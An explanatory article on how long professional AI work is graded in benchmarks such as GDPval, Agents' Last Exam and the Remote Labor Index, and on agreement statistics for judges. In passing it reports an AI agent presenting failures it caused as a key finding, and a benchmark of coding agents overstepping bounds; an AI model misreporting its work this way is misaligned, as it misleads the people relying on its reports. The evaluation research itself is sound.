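# Realism and grading rigour in benchmarks that use language models to judge long professional work

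## Why long work products are graded by language models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, which lets researchers compare AI models. Most older benchmarks for language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consist of exam questions with short answers. In 2025 and 2026, several groups published benchmarks in which the model has to do office work instead, such as building a financial model, drafting a legal memo or preparing a slide deck. A task's deliverable is the finished file or files it calls for. A professional may need hours to produce one. Many benchmark makers use another language model, called a judge, to grade the deliverables.

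### A stage plot for a touring band

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, is a benchmark of this kind. The model-testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a leaderboard with GDPval's tasks, and the leaderboard's page, *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, shows one of them in full. The model plays the audio technician of a band on a national tour and must draw the band's stage plot as a one-page PDF. joelschwartz.ca's *How to Build a Great Stage Plot* explains that a stage plot is a simple diagram of the set-up on stage that shows the venue or sound engineer where each performer will be. The band's management will send the plot to every venue before the crew unloads the equipment.

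The prompt describes a five-member band. Two singers wear in-ear monitors but also want their voices in the wedges, the floor loudspeakers that face the performers. The drummer sings without in-ear monitors and needs a wedge at about the ten o'clock position. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, which each need a DI box, a small converter between an instrument and the mixing desk. The prompt requires a landscape page with the front of the stage at the bottom, numbered lists of inputs and outputs side by side at the top, and wedges numbered counterclockwise from stage right.

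A short program could check much of this. It could count the pages, compare the width with the height, search the text for the five titles (Bass, Vox1, Vox2, Guitar, Drums), and confirm that the inputs and outputs are numbered consecutively. With more effort, it could use the labels' coordinates to test whether Vox1 is to the left of Vox2. Vox1 should be on the left because stage right means the performers' right as they face the audience, which is the viewer's left on this page.

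A plot could pass all of these checks and still be useless to the crew. The labels may overlap until nobody can read them, the drummer's wedge may point at the guitarist, or the icons for the amplifiers and the DI boxes may look so alike that a stagehand in a hurry puts down the wrong one. The band cares most about whether a crew who have never met them could set the stage from this sheet, and judging that takes somebody who can look at the drawing and imagine doing the job.

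### Exact match and where it stops working

The simplest way to grade by program is exact match, in which the program compares the model's answer with a stored correct answer, sometimes with a tolerance for rounding. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a question well suited to this method, taken from OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark about old US Treasury Bulletins. The model must find monthly defence spending in reports from 1953 and 1940, adjust for inflation with a consumer price figure, and return a number. Only one number is correct, so grading requires no judgement, and the program gives the same answer the same verdict every time.

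The stage plot has no such stored answer, partly because two technicians will draw their icons differently and partly because the prompt is open to interpretation. It exempts the technician from listing "additional instrument mics", yet the guitarist wants to hear the guitar through a wedge, so that signal has to reach the mixing desk. One competent technician might list six inputs, and another might add lines for the guitar and the bass. The prompt also puts the drum kit, or perhaps only one of its cymbals, "center down stage", which means at the front, where few bands put their drums. A technician would have to work out what the band meant. If a benchmark maker stores any one of these plots as the correct answer, the program fails all the others.

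The problem extends to scientific analysis. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) uses pass/fail grading by program, but acknowledges that such grading penalises valid claims the benchmark's makers did not anticipate.

Benchmark makers can narrow a task so that a program can grade it. In the contributor rules for *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional computer work, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no target that anyone could check objectively. They prefer a task in which the model reproduces an existing game, since a program can then compare the maps, character attributes and events with those of the original. The stage plot task could be narrowed in the same way, by giving the model a finished plot and asking for a copy. A program could grade that, but copying a plot is a different job from working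 one out.

Hua and colleagues explain that matching a short answer is good evidence of a capability, such as finding a fact in a document, but that work is complete only when another person can inspect it, use it and build on it. A reviewer cannot verify even an accurate figure without its source. In the Treasury question, the program checks only the final number, so a model that remembered or guessed the answer would score as well as one that had found the right tables.

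Short answers have also lost some of their use for telling strong models apart. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, declares benchmarks of text-only, easily graded tasks that human experts can do in several hours obsolete, because models have caught up with them. Among other options, it proposes accepting outputs that are hard to grade, which it says takes time and money.

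### Rubrics, pairwise comparisons and what their scores mean

When a judge takes over from a program, it usually works in one of two ways.

The first is with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good deliverable must meet. Experts may write one for a single task or for a type of task. For the stage plot, a criterion might be that the drawing shows a DI box for the accordion, or that the drummer's wedge stands at about ten o'clock. The judge receives the task, the deliverable and the rubric, and normally marks each criterion pass or fail. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which tests judges at this job, argues for the yes/no form because people can label such items reproducibly, whereas a graded scale needs its own design and much more subjective calibration. *ProfBench* (2025) moved from exam-style questions to expert rubrics in physics, chemistry,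 finance and consulting, and uses a language model as judge to reduce the cost. APEX-v1 and APEX-Agents, two more benchmarks of professional work, also combine expert criteria with a judge, according to the survey of earlier work in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026).

Benchmarks commonly turn the marks into one of two scores: the share of criteria that the deliverable meets, or the all-pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which the deliverable meets every criterion. If a model meets each criterion with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, its average share of criteria met is 95%, but its all-pass rate is about 36% (0.95^20) on tasks with 20 criteria and about 13% on tasks with 40. The all-pass rate is often closer to what an employer cares about, since a contract with one wrong date may be worth very little. It also gives a judge's mistakes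 more weight, because wrongly failing one criterion fails the whole task.

The other method is pairwise comparison. The judge sees two deliverables for the same task and picks the better one or calls a tie. Nobody has to write down in advance everything that makes a stage plot good. But the result is only relative, so the better of two plots may still be unusable.

From many such comparisons one can compute an Elo rating, a type of score that comes from chess. On the usual scale, the expected score of model A against model B is

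1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings and a tie counts as half a win. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives about 64%. Only the difference enters the formula. Adding 500 points to every model would change nothing, and a leaderboard's operator therefore has to fix the scale by hand. Artificial Analysis, for instance, sets one particular DeepSeek model at 1600 and places the rest around it. A rating of 1800 says nothing by itself about whether the work is fit to send to a client.

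The reliability of these scores is separate from their validity. A score is reliable if repeated gradings of the same deliverable give the same result, and valid if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. Hua and colleagues follow the educational psychologist Samuel Messick in tying validity to the conclusion someone draws from a score, so the same score may support a modest claim but not a bold one.

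Their example is another GDPval task, in which the model must build a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for US federal grants. The public rubric is worth 54 points and covers headings, length, topics and legal citations, but it omits the prompt's instruction that the tool should work for all types of applicant. A judge could apply this rubric consistently and without error, and the score would still not measure whether the tool meets that requirement.

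### GDPval and the price of expert graders

OpenAI paid experts to grade the work for GDPval's main results instead of relying on a language model. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), who introduced the benchmark in *GDPval*, argue that its tasks are too complex for automatic grading to be the main measure.

The benchmark has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. The team selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then chose the predominantly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each. The occupations include lawyers, nurses, film editors and private detectives. People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations based the tasks on their own work, and other experts reviewed each task about five times. OpenAI has made 220 of the tasks public, five per occupation, and the grading results are for these tasks.

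The paper's headline figure is an average of seven hours of expert work per task, but its appendix gives higher averages of about nine and a half hours for the public tasks and more than eight and a half for the full set. A few very long tasks raise these averages. The median is five hours for the public tasks and four for the full set. The task writers estimated the times, and other members of the occupation checked them.

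Grading works by blinded pairwise comparison. An expert from the same occupation receives the request, any reference files, and two or more unlabelled deliverables, typically one from a model and one from the human professional who wrote the task. The expert ranks them and writes down the reasons. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports each model deliverable as "better", "as good as" or "worse than" the human one. In the first round, the best of seven models won or tied 47.6% of the time. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's outputs occasionally mentioned Grok by name, and Patwardhan and colleagues admit that experts may also have recognised some models by their style.

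The procedure is careful but slow. The team drew three samples from each model for each task and had three experts grade each sample, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model over 220 tasks. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model takes more than 1,980 hours of expert time, close to a full-time working year of 2,080 hours. On a typical task, grading one model takes more than nine hours, while doing the task takes an average of seven.

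The paper gives no total for the cost of grading, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Contributors earned at least $40 an hour, which puts the minimum at about $79,000 per model. Experts took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, and that time was worth $86 by the paper's estimate. If every comparison took that long, grading a model would cost about $170,000 and take some 3,600 hours. The true cost is probably between the two, since experts read faster when they already know the task. Even at the minimum, grading the seven models in the first round would cost more than half a million dollars.

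Besides being expensive, expert grading is slow. Experts in one occupation cannot replace those in another, so every new model needs 45 comparisons by experts in each of 44 occupations, including pharmacists, lawyers and mechanical engineers. New models also come out often. The top fifteen entries on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, some of which are the same model at different effort settings, all date from July to November 2026. Grading them by OpenAI's procedure would take nearly 30,000 hours of expert time. That is too slow for a developer who wants to know whether last week's change to a model helped.

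A language model judge can start grading work from any occupation immediately, for the cost of running the model. These advantages appealed to OpenAI, which released an automated grader along with the public tasks but did not consider it a full substitute for experts. Other benchmark makers use language model judges to produce the official score.

### Realism and rigour

Realism and rigour, the two things such a benchmark is supposed to have, need definitions before anyone can say that one costs the other.

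A task is realistic to the extent that it has the inputs, instructions, file formats and length of the real job. A benchmark may be realistic in some of these ways and not in others. GDPval uses realistic file formats, including spreadsheets, slide decks, audio, video and engineering drawings, and about two thirds of its tasks come with reference files that the model has to use. Its instructions are less realistic. Its experts rated 89% of the prompts as well specified, while real requests often leave the worker to find out what the client wants. In an experiment that cut GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A score on the full prompts may therefore overstate how well a model will do with vaguer requests at work.

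Rigour is a property of the grade. A rigorous grade is correct, meaning it reflects the quality of the deliverable. It is also repeatable, which is the same as reliability, and checkable, so an outsider can trace how it was reached and find any mistake.

Grading by program can be wrong, even though its repeatability makes it look rigorous. Hua and colleagues looked at a task from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, in which the model writes a script to upload a list of users to online storage and six tests decide whether the script passes. They wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded five made-up users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. When they went through the tests for all 25 public tasks of the same type, they found 13 in which a deliverable could alter the source data and still pass. They were able to find these faults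 because the grading was checkable, and in the upload task one additional test was enough to fail all three faulty scripts.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a related gap in coding. In its *Research Update* (2025), AI agents from early 2025 attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. They often wrote code that worked but couldn't easily be used as is because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. METR concludes that automatic scoring may overstate how well agents perform in practice.

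Benchmarks are thought to trade realism against verifiability, because the closer a task comes to real work, the more different deliverables are acceptable and the less a program can check. The grade then depends on judgement, which is expensive from experts and of uncertain quality from a language model. Sun and colleagues write more broadly that existing benchmarks "often trade away one of realism, breadth, or verifiability". They designed *Agents' Last Exam* to avoid this loss by checking deliverables or intermediate milestones against references and rubrics from experts.

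The trade-off between realism and rigour is best treated as a claim to be tested. If judges grade realistic deliverables about as correctly and repeatably as experts do, benchmark makers can use long, open tasks with little loss of rigour. If the grades change with the wording of the rubric, or with which company's model does the judging, rigour does suffer, and a precise-looking score may obscure the loss. The APEX-SWE tests are a reason to scrutinise the alternatives just as closely, since a judge need only be better than the program or panel of experts that a benchmark maker could actually have used instead.

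## Benchmarks graded by programs or by people

Some benchmarks of long professional tasks use no language model judge, or use one for only a small part of the grading. They show how much of a real job can be kept in a task that a program has to score, and how much work grading takes when people do it.

### Tasks that code can score

*Agents' Last Exam* uses programs to grade AI agents on professional work. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and reacting to the results. Sun and colleagues, led from the University of California, Berkeley, collected the tasks from more than 250 experts, who uploaded past projects that had taken them days or weeks. The agent works on a remote computer with the profession's own software, such as a film editor's compositing program or an engineer's simulation package. It saves its deliverables in one folder, and a script compares them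 with reference files that the agent cannot open. The June 2026 version has 1,490 tasks, of which 323 were still awaiting final quality control.

In one manufacturing task, the agent plans the path of a cutting tool that mills a part. A script simulates the path and looks for collisions, and any collision sets the score to zero. Otherwise it simulates the finished part and measures how far its surface lies from that of the reference part, using 10,000 sample points. The score is

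0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of points within 2.0 mm).

If 60% of the points are within 0.3 mm and 90% are within 2 mm, the agent gets 0.69. Sun and colleagues call this pattern "gate-and-score", and it is the most common in the benchmark. The gate denies credit for a part that has almost the right shape if machining it would have crashed the machine. The score is repeatable, and anyone with the files can check it. But it doesn't account for machining time or tool wear, which a workshop would also care about.

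A gate can penalise missing files more than a client would. In one music task, the agent must turn an orchestral recording into a printed score, a MIDI file (which stores the notes for playback) and a screenshot of the notation program. Claude Opus 4.7 exported the MIDI file but apparently neither of the others, so it scored zero before any script had compared the notes. A client would probably have asked for the missing files and then listened to the music.

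The paper describes five tasks in detail, and in all five someone has already made the decisions that would be hardest to grade. In the injection-moulding task, the agent receives the pressure and cooling settings instead of choosing them, runs a simulation and reports figures that must fall within 1% of a hidden solution. In an animation task, it copies a movement from a video. In a radiology task, two readers have each drawn a box around collapsed lung tissue on nine chest X-rays, and the agent picks the better box for each X-ray. These five tasks may not represent the whole benchmark, but their design follows from its rule that every output needs something measurable to compare. They keep the real software, the file formats and many of the steps, but remove much of the choice about what to make.

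Sun and colleagues give three reasons for avoiding language models as judges. A new release of the judge could change the agents' ranking, a broad question about whether something looks right cannot separate nearly correct work from correct work, and anyone can rerun code on saved files without paying for a model. When they scanned their public scoring code, 93.2% of the workflows relied on code alone, but 6.8% still called a language model. Most of the workflows that call a model involve images or video, and the model answers narrow questions, such as whether the texture on a 3D object is correct "enough to pass".

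That share is small partly because the reviewers dropped a proposed task, or had it redesigned, if the only way to score it was to ask a model whether the result looked right. Language models still grade written prose. In a task on equity research, for example, code checks the workbook and a language model marks the text against a rubric.

### Checking only the end state

Zapier, whose software connects business applications, takes a different approach to grading by program in *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026). An agent works in simulated versions of 47 applications on tasks in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. In one task, a Zoom meeting and a calendar event overlap. The agent has to find the spreadsheet policy that decides which takes priority, mark the other as rescheduled in its title, and post a summary with both ID numbers to a Slack channel.

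When the agent has finished, a program grades it on the state of the simulated applications, regardless of the steps it took, and gives no partial credit. Some checks fail the agent for doing things it should not have done, so it cannot pass by emailing everyone in the company to reach the right person. To test whether the tasks were solvable, Shepard and Salimans gave models a sheet of hints for each task, and even small models then completed around 80% to 100% of them.

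Every task must change something the program can observe. Where a task calls for judgement, such as deciding how promising a sales lead is, the agent records its decision in a field, which the program checks. This tests the decision but not the reasoning behind it. Text checks look for exact strings, so a Slack summary that no colleague could follow would pass if it contained the required names and numbers.

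The tasks are further from real work than those in *Agents' Last Exam*. Shepard and Salimans took patterns from the workflows of Zapier's customers, focusing on those that had drawn complaints about its AI agents, and used language models to generate tasks from them. They then made the easy tasks harder, for example by adding irrelevant records, misleadingly similar names and policies that override one another. They list a lack of realism among the risks of this method, and there is some reason for concern. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds that many automatically generated benchmarks capture only simplified fragments of real work, though its example is another benchmark, ColBench.

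Shepard and Salimans chose not to use a model as a judge, partly to keep one model's score from depending on how another model grades it. They concede that tasks written by models carry some of the same risk.

Someone has to choose the scoring rule, even when a program applies it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a second version of AutomationBench, which splits the checks into objectives that the agent must achieve and guardrails that it must not break. The score is the share of objectives achieved, or zero if the agent breaks a guardrail. An agent that achieves nine objectives out of ten and breaks no guardrails gets 0.9 from Artificial Analysis but 0 from Zapier. Zapier gives no partial credit because, it says, businesses do not want half-finished workflows. That is plausible for a payroll run but less so for a list of sales leads.

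In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led Zapier's leaderboard with 9.9%, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 9.6%. Yet Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved. The two models may have had different strengths, or each may have solved hard tasks partly by luck. The leaderboard uses one run per task, which is too few to distinguish between these explanations.

### An analyst's job as a single value

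AA-AnalystAgent, a data analysis benchmark, asks every question five times to account for luck. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026), the benchmark has 80 questions in 14 fields, including healthcare spending, weather data and financial models. For each question, the agent receives a folder of spreadsheets and documents, analyses them with Python and submits only a number or a label.

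The main score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on all five attempts. As with the all-pass rate, the chances multiply, so a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt gives an expected score of only about 59%. When the benchmark launched in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 54%. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 81% of the questions at least once but only 41% every time. GPT-6.2 Astra has since raised the top score to 62.5%. The repeated attempts measure the model's consistency but don't test the reliability of the grading.

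A judge first compares each answer with a reference answer written by a person. A program then passes any answer that equals the reference value, in the same unit and at the precision the question asks for, even if the judge failed it. The program can't fail an answer, so it corrects judgments that are too strict but not ones that are too lenient. Comparing two values is also much easier for a judge than marking a whole financial model.

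Artificial Analysis writes that judgement and expertise matter more in an analyst's job than arithmetic, because an analyst has to interpret sources and decide which exceptions apply. The questions test these skills indirectly, since a wrong interpretation usually leads to a wrong number. Artificial Analysis classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models and found that the model had committed early to a wrong interpretation in 57% of them.

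But a number leaves out most of what an analyst hands over. The grading doesn't cover whether the workings are clear or whether the agent has warned the reader about a doubtful source. If two defensible methods give different values, only the value that matches the reference passes. An analyst writing a real report could state the assumption and let the client decide, but the agent is instructed to submit the value without an explanation.

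### What a reasonable client would accept

People can grade work even when nobody has defined a value or measurable end state to check. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The work includes game development, architecture, product design and video. Projects took an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one of the longest public examples, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of its features, which the freelancer reported took 60 hours.

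Evaluators receive the client's brief, the freelancer's deliverable and the AI's. They decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's deliverable as the commissioned work, and explain why in writing. Three evaluators grade each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the freelancer.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics, but found that a deliverable could meet the items and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. The stage plot poses the same difficulty. Their review of about 400 gradings found corrupted files in 17.6% of deliverables and incomplete work in 35.7%. A program could detect at least some of these faults, but it would probably have missed much of the largest category, poor quality, at 45.6%. This included childlike drawings, robotic voice-overs,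 and web games that worked but had amateurish graphics.

Inter-rater agreement on the automation rate was 94.4%. That is less impressive than it looks, because the best agent at launch succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects (about six), and two people will easily agree that a corrupted or half-finished file is unacceptable. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as deliverables became more complex. When evaluators compared two AI deliverables for the same project, agreement was 56.9%, against 33% by chance. Most of those comparisons must have been between two failures, where it is harder to say which is closer to success. Outright contradictions, where one evaluator preferred the first deliverable and another the second, were rare, at 5.9%.

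The benchmark launched in October 2025, and the top score was still only 4% when Brand and Burnham reported on it in February 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Part of the rise since the launch could be due to better working conditions for the agents, which at first had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The benchmark's makers later extended the time and installed more programs. But Brand and Burnham note that these changes were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4%, so the changes cannot explain most of the increase.

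The grade still depends on how well evaluators imagine a client. They took 11.4 minutes on average and were asked to take no more than 20. That is long enough to notice that a video lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes, but perhaps not to discover that a 3D model is awkward to edit. Brand and Burnham say they don't know what is done to make experts judge the work as a customer with money at stake would, rather than by superficial features.

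Human grading also limits which work the benchmark can include. Mazeika and colleagues considered 43 of Upwork's 64 categories eligible. They excluded search-engine optimisation because its results take time to appear, and back-end programming because evaluators could not easily assess it on the web platform they used. They also excluded tutoring and project management, which require contact with clients or colleagues. The final set covers 23 categories and leans towards work that people can look at or listen to.

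### Epoch grades its own work

Epoch AI uses its own tasks, so it doesn't have to imagine a client. The idea comes from its essay *How close is AI to taking my job*, which proposes picking tasks people regularly do at work and regularly checking how well AI can do them, even if the assessment is subjective. The essay's author, Anson Ho, tried this in February 2026, and the AI agents failed all of his tasks.

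*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the experiment to a set of tasks called the Epoch Automation Reports, which includes graphic design, data analysis and research project planning. The models have to find the context and use the tools that an employee would. Epoch grades the results by hand, using rubrics that set out what it expects of its staff. A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these deliverables if a person had submitted them.

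Some of the faults would be hard to anticipate when writing a grading script. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too small a text budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program could count the missing answers, but only if somebody had thought of the problem beforehand. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but drew a chart too crowded to communicate anything effectively.

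The tasks are about as realistic as benchmark tasks can be, but they come from a single research organisation, and a law firm or a hospital would have different requirements. The set of tasks also changes as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Removing a task that models have mastered lowers the average score, so scores from before and after the removal are not directly comparable.

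*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. But the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale.

This could mean that human graders see a difference that automatic grading misses, but the comparison cannot establish that, because the tasks changed along with the graders. The index combines other people's benchmarks, including many in mathematics and software engineering, while the hand-graded tasks are Epoch's office work. Two models can tie overall and still differ by subject, even when the grading method stays the same. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows this for the previous pair. GPT-6 Astra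 scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Those two models, close on the index, also tied when Epoch graded them by hand in October.

The November result does show that a tie on the index is a poor guide to which model will do better at one organisation's work. Somebody would have to grade the same deliverables both ways to find out how much the grader contributes.

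### Realism, rigour and cost

Brand and Burnham compare the Remote Labor Index with GDPval and APEX-Agents. The table adds *Agents' Last Exam*.

| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Human time per task | Grading of one deliverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' past projects | Days or weeks | Programs, with a judge for some tasks |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers' past projects | 29 hours on average | Three evaluators, about 11 minutes each |
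| GDPval | Devised by experts | 7 hours on average | Three experts, more than an hour each |
| APEX-Agents | Devised by experts | 2 hours on average | A judge with a rubric |

These four benchmarks do not show a direct trade-off between realism and rigour, since the longest and most authentic tasks do not have the weakest grading. Some real projects that take many hours are graded by programs and others by panels of people, while the benchmark that relies wholly on a language-model judge has the shortest tasks. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern.

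A benchmark can be realistic in one respect and not in another. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects but gives the agent only the files it needs, while APEX-Agents uses invented tasks but sets them in deliberately cluttered folders. In all three benchmarks that Brand and Burnham review, the agent receives one fixed set of instructions and cannot ask questions or respond to feedback, regardless of how the work is graded. They therefore expect high scores to indicate that an agent is a useful assistant for isolated tasks, more than that it can replace a person in a whole job.

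Cost also explains some of the differences. If building the grading system costs F and grading one model costs v, then grading n models costs F + n × v. For *Agents' Last Exam*, F is large because each task needs an expert to specify it, engineers to write and test the scoring code, and a committee to check that the limits are neither too tight nor too loose. Where code does the scoring, v is close to zero. Human grading has a low F and a high v, so programs soon become the less expensive option for a benchmark that has to cover dozens of models.

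The Remote Labor Index shows that human grading can take far less time than it does in GDPval. Three evaluators for each of 240 projects, at 11.4 minutes each, spend less than 140 hours per model, compared with more than 1,980 for GDPval, even though the projects take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. This is partly because GDPval's experts grade three samples from each model for each task. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators also only have to decide whether the work is acceptable and can stop once they are confident, so they inspect it less thoroughly.

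A larger budget would pay for more evaluators or scoring code, but some limits would remain. Programs can grade only measurable output, so a benchmark maker who uses only programs has to narrow open-ended tasks or leave them out, which makes the benchmark less realistic. People can grade more open-ended work, but they may disagree about it even when they have plenty of time. Benchmark makers can also give up breadth in return for graders who know exactly what they need, as Epoch does by testing only its own work.

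How much time a language-model judge could save depends on the human grading it replaces. On the Remote Labor Index, it would replace only about 34 minutes per project, and in 2025 Mazeika and colleagues considered automated graders incapable of even that, because inspecting the files takes complex computer use. The 34-minute figure comes from a round in which almost every deliverable failed, often for obvious reasons. Good deliverables probably take longer to check, so human grading will probably take longer as scores rise.

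## What an agreement figure can and cannot show

Researchers usually check whether a judge can replace human graders by having both grade the same deliverables and reporting how often their verdicts agree. This percentage is easy to misread. On some benchmarks, a grader that never opens the files would agree with the human graders 70% of the time, and a judge that is right about 99% of individual criteria may still fail two in five flawless deliverables.

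### What a grader with no skill would score

To measure agreement on GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues turn each verdict into a number: 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. If H is an expert's verdict and A is the automated grader's, then

agreement = mean of 1 − |H − A|.

Identical verdicts count as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie paired with a preference as 0.5. Applying the same formula to two experts' verdicts gives the inter-rater agreement. The paper reports 66% agreement between the automated grader and the experts, and 71% among the experts themselves. These figures mean little without knowing what an unskilled grader would score.

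A grader that chooses between 0 and 1 by coin flip gets 50% agreement on average, whatever the experts think. When the expert prefers one of the deliverables, the coin matches half the time, so it averages 0.5. When the expert calls a tie, the coin is always half a point away and again scores 0.5. A grader therefore does better than chance only if its agreement is above 50%.

A grader that always prefers the human's work can do much better. Its verdict A is always 0, so its agreement is the mean of 1 − H, which is 1 minus the model's mean score. Without reading any of the work, this grader reaches 70% agreement for a model that averages 0.3 and 90% for a model that averages 0.1.

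GDPval reports that both kinds of agreement are highest for the less capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to weak deliverables being easier to tell apart from human ones. That is plausible, but agreement would also rise because graders who nearly always pick the human's work will usually make the same choice.

Graders can also match labels by relying on clues that have little to do with quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested graders that were blind to the quality being judged, and they still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public data sets.

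### Correcting for chance

Statisticians have long had measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, describes Cohen's kappa as one of the earliest and most common. It applies to two graders who sort the same items into categories:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed share of items on which they agree and P_e is the share expected if each had handed out the same mix of verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

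Suppose an expert and a judge each pass 90% of the criteria in a rubric. If their verdicts were independent, they would both pass 81% of the criteria and both fail 1%, so the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is 82%. If they agree on 90% of the criteria, kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. If each had passed only half the criteria, P_e would be 50% and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

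Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement. Its formula is 1 − D_o / D_e, in which D_o measures how much the graders actually disagree and D_e how much they would disagree by chance. It works with any number of graders and with missing verdicts, and the researcher can choose how much each kind of disagreement counts. Weighted kappa also counts close but unequal verdicts as partial agreement.

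GDPval's verdicts are ordered, with a tie lying between the two preferences. James recommends weighted kappa for such scales, and alpha can handle them too, although Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and alpha less directly applicable to GDPval because of this ordering. The table shows weighted kappa, calculated with GDPval's own distance |H − A|, for an invented model. The experts prefer this model's deliverables 20% of the time, rate them as ties 20% and reject them 60%, for a mean score of 0.3.

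| Grader | Agreement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin between the two deliverables | 50% | 0 |
| Always calls a tie | 60% | 0 |
| Always prefers the human's work | 70% | 0 |
| Gives the same mix of verdicts as the experts and agrees with them 70% of the time | 70% | 0.25 |

The last two graders have the same agreement, but only one of them has learned anything from the deliverables.

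One weakness of kappa is that it can be near zero despite high agreement when one verdict is very common. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds, the judge Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for one type of violation and −0.01 for another, which was rare. For example, if 2 runs in 100 contain a violation, and the judge misses both and flags one harmless run, it agrees with the human on 97% of the runs. Chance agreement is 97.04%, so kappa is −0.01.

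An agreement figure of 97% doesn't show whether the judge is any good when the sample contains only two violations. It is more informative to report separately how often the judge passes what it should fail (false passes) and how often it fails what it should pass (false fails).

The choice of items can matter as much as the choice of measure. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine companies in about 541,000 judgements of short text answers. On MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement for all 21 judges, which the paper attributes to chance agreement.

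Chance agreement cannot explain the whole gap between the percentage and the kappa. If the three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The percentage leaves out pairs that the humans called a tie, while the kappa appears to include them, so much of the gap probably comes from the judges' difficulty with ties.

### Human agreement as a ceiling

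Researchers often compare a judge's agreement with the agreement between people. They reason that if two experts agree on 71% of the verdicts, a judge shouldn't be expected to agree with them more often. The comparison is useful because it shows how hard the grading is. On MT-Bench, a kappa of 0.51 is mediocre on its own but no worse than the agreement between human graders, for which *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.478, though the two calculations may have treated ties differently.

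However, a judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each question has a right answer, yes or no, and each expert gets it right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), so their agreement is 68%. A perfect judge would agree with each of them 80% of the time. A judge that agrees with each expert 68% of the time is as accurate as one expert, which may be good enough, but it still gets one verdict in five wrong.

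Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed the same effect in a simulation. Two annotators labelled items with some randomness, and a statistical model learned from their labels. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's with them was about 0.35. The model always chose the likelier label, so it avoided the random errors that made the annotators disagree. When the model lacked information that the annotators had used, its agreement with them could fall below their agreement with each other.

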